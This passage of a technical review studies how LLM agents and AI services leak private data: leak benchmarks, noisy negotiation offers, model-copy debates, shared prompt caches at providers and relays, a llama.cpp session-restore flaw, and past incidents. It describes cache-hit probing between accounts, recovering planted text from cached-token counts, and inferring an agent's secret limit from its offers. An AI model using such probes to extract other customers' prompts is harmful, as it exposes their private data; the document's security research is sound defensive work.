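The 68.9% in AgentLeak isn't necessarily worse than the 4.0% in *Loose Lips*. A typical AgentLeak task has 26 unneeded fields, and a run counts as a leak if any of them appears. If each field leaked independently, a rate of 4.4% per field would make 69% of runs leak.

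Several of these judges would miss a leak that occurs through ordinary bargaining. Suppose the piano buyer's agent, whose limit is 900, offers 850, then 890, then 899, and writes "I'm afraid that's all I can do." The seller now knows the limit almost exactly, but Liu's rule wouldn't count this as a disclosure because the number 900 never appears, and the judge in *Loose Lips* is told that "Inferences and implications do not count." The judges in MAGPIE and MuPPET may catch such a hint if the wording makes it clear enough. But a judge of a single transcript can't detect statistical traces like those that revealed PINs in lists of random numbers. If the transcript has no time stamps, the judge also can't see that the agent hesitated before refusing 905.

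Judges can also find leaks that aren't there. In MAGPIE, the question to the judge contains the secret, for example whether one can infer that a chairman has a financial interest in a project. A judge who knows the secret may see hints of it in remarks that the agent would have made anyway. To check for this, researchers could run the same negotiation with a different secret and ask a judge to match each transcript to its secret. The rates above were measured without such a comparison, so they can't show whether a secret changed what an agent wrote.

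### Adding noise to the buyer's offers

The private negotiation mechanism by Rani protects the offers themselves, which most text judges ignore. It starts from an agent that moves steadily toward its limit θ. In round t of T, this agent offers

oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁) · (t/T)^α

where o₁ is a starting point and α controls how quickly the agent gives ground. Suppose the piano buyer's agent starts from 600, has a limit of 900 and makes three offers, with α = 1. It offers 700, 800 and 900. A seller who knows the formula and the starting point needs only the offer of 700. A third of the way from 600 is 100 dollars, so the limit must be 900.

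Rani's agent adds normally distributed noise to each offer, with the standard deviation

σₜ = σ_max · (1 − t/T)^β

and a floor of 0.05 on a scale where the range of possible limits is 1. To prove that the sequence of offers satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, Rani bounds the privacy loss in each round and adds up the rounds. This works because limits at most Δ apart lead to offers that, before noise, are also at most Δ apart in every round. The public ceiling that the proof assumes adds no further loss, because it doesn't depend on the buyer's limit.

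Rani lists five values of ε from 0.1 to 5 in describing the experiments, but gives no total ε for the main results, which use σ_max = 0.25. By the paper's formula, that total is above 28, as calculated earlier. Lowering it to 1 over three rounds would require noise in each round with a standard deviation three times the entire range of possible limits. If piano buyers' limits lie between 500 and 1,100 dollars, the noise on every offer would have a standard deviation of 1,800 dollars.

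The noise in the main experiment is much smaller. On the same piano scale and with β = 1, its standard deviation is 100 dollars for the first offer, 50 for the next and 30 for the last. A seller who estimated the buyer's limit from the first offer alone would typically be off by 300 dollars, but one who used the last offer would be off by only 30. The mechanism hides small differences between limits fairly well but barely hides large ones. Using all three offers, the seller could tell a limit of 900 dollars from one of 890 with an advantage of at most 0.14, but could tell 900 from 800 with an advantage of 0.93.

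These figures assume a public ceiling too high for the offers to reach. In the experiments, the agent never offered more than its private limit, which makes the last round far more revealing. With offers capped this way, half of the final offers would equal the limit of 900 dollars, and another third would lie between 870 and 900. A seller who took the final offer as the limit would be within 30 dollars, or 0.05 on Rani's scale, in 84% of negotiations that reach the last round.

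The attackers in Rani's 3,000 simulated negotiations did much worse than that. With noise, their accuracy fell by 43 to 50 percentage points, to about 40% at most. Either many negotiations ended before the last round, or the attackers missed a very simple rule. If they missed the rule, their failure is poor evidence of privacy.

Rani measures deal quality by dividing the final price by the agent's limit and treats a higher ratio as better, although a higher ratio is worse for a buyer. The table shows the ratio converted into a price for the piano, for a separate set of runs with different amounts of noise.

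| σ_max | Limit guessed to within 0.05 | Negotiations that succeeded | Price for a buyer with a limit of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 93.2% | 800 dollars |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 91.2% | 810 dollars |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 91.8% | 817 dollars |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 90.5% | 839 dollars |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 90.5% | 859 dollars |

Without noise, the price would have been 801 dollars and the buyer would have saved 99 dollars. At the highest noise level, she gives up 58 dollars of that saving for the extra privacy. Negotiations at σ_max = 0.25 also took 1.43 times as long as without noise, which gives the seller more offers to study.

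The mechanism might still suit a buyer who expects to negotiate with the same seller again and would lose more later if he knew her limit. But Rani's analysis covers only passive observers, and a seller can choose his counteroffers to test which prices the buyer's agent accepts.

### Debates between copies of one model

Debaters usually argue from shared material, so they have less to hide from each other than negotiators do, but some experiments give them private information. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, both debaters bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory and wrote down their reasons. In most debates, the opponent saw neither the bet nor the reasons. Each side also wrote its speech before seeing the other's for that round.

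There were 60 debates between different models and three sets of 60 between copies of the same model.

| Debates | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Copies, with public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 |

The prompt in the debates between copies also said that the opponent was equally capable. That is a good reason to be less confident, so the lower bets don't necessarily mean that a model recognises itself. Making the bets public barely changed the averages, so the debaters apparently bluffed little when the opponent could see their bets.

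A copy of a model can sometimes guess its opponent's private bet without any leak. When Prasad and Nguyen told copies of o3-mini that their chance of winning was 50%, every copy opened with a bet of exactly 50, so anyone who knew the model could have predicted the opponent's bet before the debate began. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening bets in the same setting had a standard deviation of 26 points, so a copy's own bet would have been a poor guide to its opponent's.

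Other debate protocols keep information from the judge or from the debaters. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate without knowing the judges' prior beliefs. They also describe earlier experiments in which both debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did in that setting, but debates without hidden information haven't consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly. The debaters are supposed to reveal whatever parts of the hidden text support their case, so the text isn't secret in the way the buyer's limit is.

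Prasad and Nguyen study confidence, and Carro and colleagues study the judges' accuracy. Neither study measures whether a debater can infer its opponent's private reasoning from the opponent's speeches, or whether a copy of the opponent would do this better than a different model. *Loose Lips* comes closer, because it tests both senders and receivers that share a model and ones that don't. Sharma and colleagues write that same-model pairs leaked least, but their figures for individual pairs don't clearly support this. Averaged over all senders, leakage ranged only from 2.3 to 2.6% depending on the receiver.

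Even a clear difference there would tell us only about what the sender states, not what a copy of it can infer. To test inference directly, researchers could give one debater a randomly chosen secret, such as a fact it must not use, and have both a copy of that debater and a different model guess the secret from the same speeches. If the copy guessed better, using one model for both sides would itself weaken confidentiality, even when the debaters exchange only text.

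## Measurements and incidents in services people use

Researchers ran most of the cache attacks described earlier on their own servers. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 to see whether each reused one customer's cached text for another.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues owned both the "victim" and the "attacker" accounts. To produce a likely cache hit, the first account sent 5,000 random letters and the second sent a prompt that began with the same 4,750. To produce a miss, they sent fresh random letters. They collected 250 response times of each kind and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

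D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within time t. D is therefore also the advantage, in this sample, of an observer who picks the best cutoff and calls every faster response a hit.

The researchers reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured, D, had a probability below 10⁻⁸ without caching. For samples of this size, that probability is roughly e^(−250D²), so D had to exceed about 0.27. This threshold makes false alarms extremely unlikely, but the test would usually have missed a cache that gave observers an advantage of 0.2.

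The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

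The count of eight is a minimum because the timing test can miss caching. It found no difference at DeepSeek, whose replies include the number of tokens read from its cache, even though those numbers proved that the researchers had produced cache hits. The numbers also showed that DeepSeek kept its users' caches separate.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts token by token and failed. They couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token, and their own guesses spoiled any repeat measurement.

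The researchers notified the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

### The boundaries providers promise now

According to OpenAI's current documentation, organisations don't share caches. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page, caches on some platforms are also separated by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page gives a different boundary from Anthropic's page for Claude models on Google's cloud.

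| Service | Who may share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | One organisation, within one processing region |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | One workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organisation |
| Claude on Google Cloud | One organisation, according to Anthropic; one project, according to Google Cloud |

An operator who relies on separate Google Cloud projects to keep clients apart should probably assume the wider boundary until the two companies agree.

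Within one account, cache hits can be detected without timing responses, because OpenAI and Anthropic both report how many input tokens came from the cache and charge less for them. If an app that serves both the piano's buyer and its seller from one account passes these counts on, the seller could see whether a text she submits matches something the buyer's agent sent. OpenAI lets the app give each client a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent "cache-hit probing". Anthropic's customers can use separate workspaces, but *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 100 per organisation.

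### Relays that merge their customers

Many people reach these models through a relay such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models under one account and forwards requests to the providers. If the relay sends every customer's requests with its own API key, the provider treats those customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether accounts share a cache at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three showed sharing between accounts when accessed through OpenRouter, but none did when accessed directly. At Groq, every response that reported a token count showed a hit on the other account's text, and at Fireworks the timing difference was unmistakable. At OpenAI only 4.8% of requests hit, but the prompts were random, so even one hit means the accounts share a cache. The sharing disappeared when each customer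 supplied their own provider key. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after receiving an invitation.

Sun, Cai and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Isonomy*, found the problem again in August 2026. Their basic test takes four requests from two accounts, here called Alice and Bob:

1. Alice sends a new random text P. The count of cached tokens should be zero.
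2. Bob sends P. A positive count means that he has read Alice's cache entry.
3. Alice sends P again. A positive count confirms that the cache was working.
4. Bob sends an unrelated text. A zero count confirms that the service doesn't report hits for everything.

One study examined whether one account could read another's cache on 28 of OpenRouter's most-used proprietary chat models. This was possible on at least one route for 12 models and not possible on the route tested for one. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and four remained untested. The 12 models accounted for about a third of the 28 models' token volume.

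Shared caches at the providers could have produced the same result. To check, Sun and colleagues repeated the test on one route with separate provider keys. Bob read Alice's entry in all five trials with OpenRouter's key and in none of five with separate keys. This difference is unlikely to be chance, so OpenRouter's key was probably responsible. But the test doesn't show that separate keys always work, because zero failures in five trials is compatible with a failure rate of around 40%.

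The researchers also examined five open-source programs that companies use to run their own relays. None assigned each customer a separate provider key by default, and when customers shared a key, all five leaked cache hits for both OpenAI and Anthropic models.

On one route, the team recovered eight consecutive words from a text they had planted. They knew that each word was one of four candidates, so the text contained 16 bits, slightly more than a four-digit PIN. This goes beyond what Gu and colleagues achieved in 2024, mainly because exact token counts are much easier to read than response times. The recovery required stable routing and a short list of candidates, which other routes often lacked.

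A relay can fix this by attaching a customer identifier to every request, if the provider uses the identifier to separate caches. Placing the identifier after the public part of the prompt preserves most of the savings from caching. In a replay of 5,713 requests, this placement raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5%. The identifier that Sun and colleagues tested at one provider separated the caches, but the documentation didn't guarantee that it would.

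### Can customers detect each other's load?

Separate caches don't prevent a customer from noticing that someone else's long request is slowing the server. Sun and Xiao tested for this on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services in a study published in November 2026. In each trial, they sent one request with either a new prompt of about 100,000 tokens or more, or one of 64 tokens. They sent four short requests just before it and 16 just after, then tried to tell from the response times which prompt they had used.

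| Service | Advantage from the request's own time | Advantage from a request sent just after it | Upper limit for the later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The first column is the positive control, which shows that the long prompt created work that took noticeable time. The last column gives the largest advantage compatible with the data at 95% confidence, and all three values are within what measurement noise alone would produce. Sun and Xiao double the largest value to estimate that someone sending a later request could distinguish a cache hit from a miss with an advantage of at most 0.074. This estimate assumes that a hit is no easier to notice than the extra work in the test.

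This is good evidence that an ordinary customer can't watch strangers' traffic by timing their own requests. It is weaker evidence that a determined observer can't, because they could combine several requests. When Sun and Xiao analysed all 16 later requests together, the upper limits rose to as much as 0.17, but longer runs brought them down to about 0.06.

The results also average over many machines. If a provider had 500 machines and sent each request to a random one, about 1 in 500 short requests would land behind the long one. Even if the delay were obvious in those cases, the average advantage would be about 0.002, far too small for this test to detect. An observer who found a way to reach the victim's machine could get a much larger advantage.

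Sun and Xiao tried to make requests more likely to meet on the same machine by giving all the requests in a trial the same cached opening, because OpenAI sends such requests to machines that hold it. They still found no effect, but with only 196 trials the upper limit for OpenAI was 0.138. Another OpenAI run used prompts of 16,384 tokens. Its control, the request's own response time, gave an advantage of only 0.115, so finding no effect on other requests is weak evidence that there is none.

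All the requests came from the researchers' own accounts and contained fresh random text, so the test measured only whether load is visible. It couldn't have detected a cache that customers share by mistake.

### Several people on one local server

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) found that running a model on one's own computer, which keeps prompts away from a provider, doesn't keep them away from other people who use that computer as a server. The tests used llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, with four models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

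The llama.cpp server has an optional feature that saves a conversation's state and restores it later. Researchers gave two clients different valid keys. One client saved a conversation containing a secret, and the other asked the server to restore it. The server did so in all 200 trials. It checked that the second client had a valid key, but not whether the saved conversation belonged to that client.

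The researchers then asked each model to continue the restored conversation. The models repeated the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Nemotron in half of its 50 trials, and Phi-4 once. Phi-4's low rate offers little protection, because the other client already had the entire conversation and could have asked about it in another way.

The server also shared cached prompts between clients. For each model, Ibrahim and colleagues timed 50 requests with cached openings and 50 without, and all the cached ones were faster, even over the internet. With Gemma, the first token took 0.3 seconds with a cached opening and 3.0 seconds without. The difference is easy to detect because consumer hardware processes prompts slowly.

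Text also stayed in the server's memory. After 12 clients had used the server one after another, the researchers found 110 copies of prompts in its memory, from 11 of the clients. A patch that erased some of the memory reduced this to 78 copies, still from 11 clients. Another client can't read this memory over the network, though a program running under the same user account might. LM Studio, a desktop app for local models, also wrote prompts to a log file by default. The researchers found no more prompts on disk after turning this setting off, and none from Ollama, a similar program.

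A count on 4 July 2026 found 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It does not show how many have the flaw, which affects only llama.cpp servers with the saving feature turned on and matters only if several people use the same server.

### When customers saw each other's data

The best-documented incident happened in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), a bug let some users see the titles of another person's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. During a nine-hour window, the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

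The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user data from a database. Many requests shared each connection to the database and collected their replies in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the next request received that reply. Usually this caused an error. But if the reply was the type of data that the next request expected, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person. A change OpenAI made that morning had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that the data belong to the user who asked for them.

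In July 2025, TechCrunch reported a flaw in Meta's AI chatbot that resembles the one in llama.cpp. Meta identified each prompt and its answer by a number, but its servers didn't check whether the person requesting that number was allowed to see them. The security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found that this gave access to other people's prompts and answers. Meta had fixed the flaw in January 2025 and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

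A month before that report, the project-management company Asana disclosed a bug in its new connector, which gave AI assistants access to customers' data. BleepingComputer reported that the bug might have exposed information from about 1,000 customers to users at other companies.

These incidents all began outside the language model. A database library and a connector had faults, a permission check was missing, and the relays' shared caches result from how the relays use their keys. Even in the llama.cpp test, where the model repeated the secret, the server had already given the conversation to the wrong client. Telling the model to keep secrets or adding noise to its choice of words would not have prevented any of these incidents. Routine checks of who owns the data would have stopped at least the ChatGPT, Meta and llama.cpp failures.

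Publicly reported incidents probably understate how much models themselves disclose, because software faults are easier to recognise. A ChatGPT user who sees a stranger's conversation titles knows that something has gone wrong, but when a model tells a piano seller that the buyer can pay "up to 900", the seller has no reason to report a fault.
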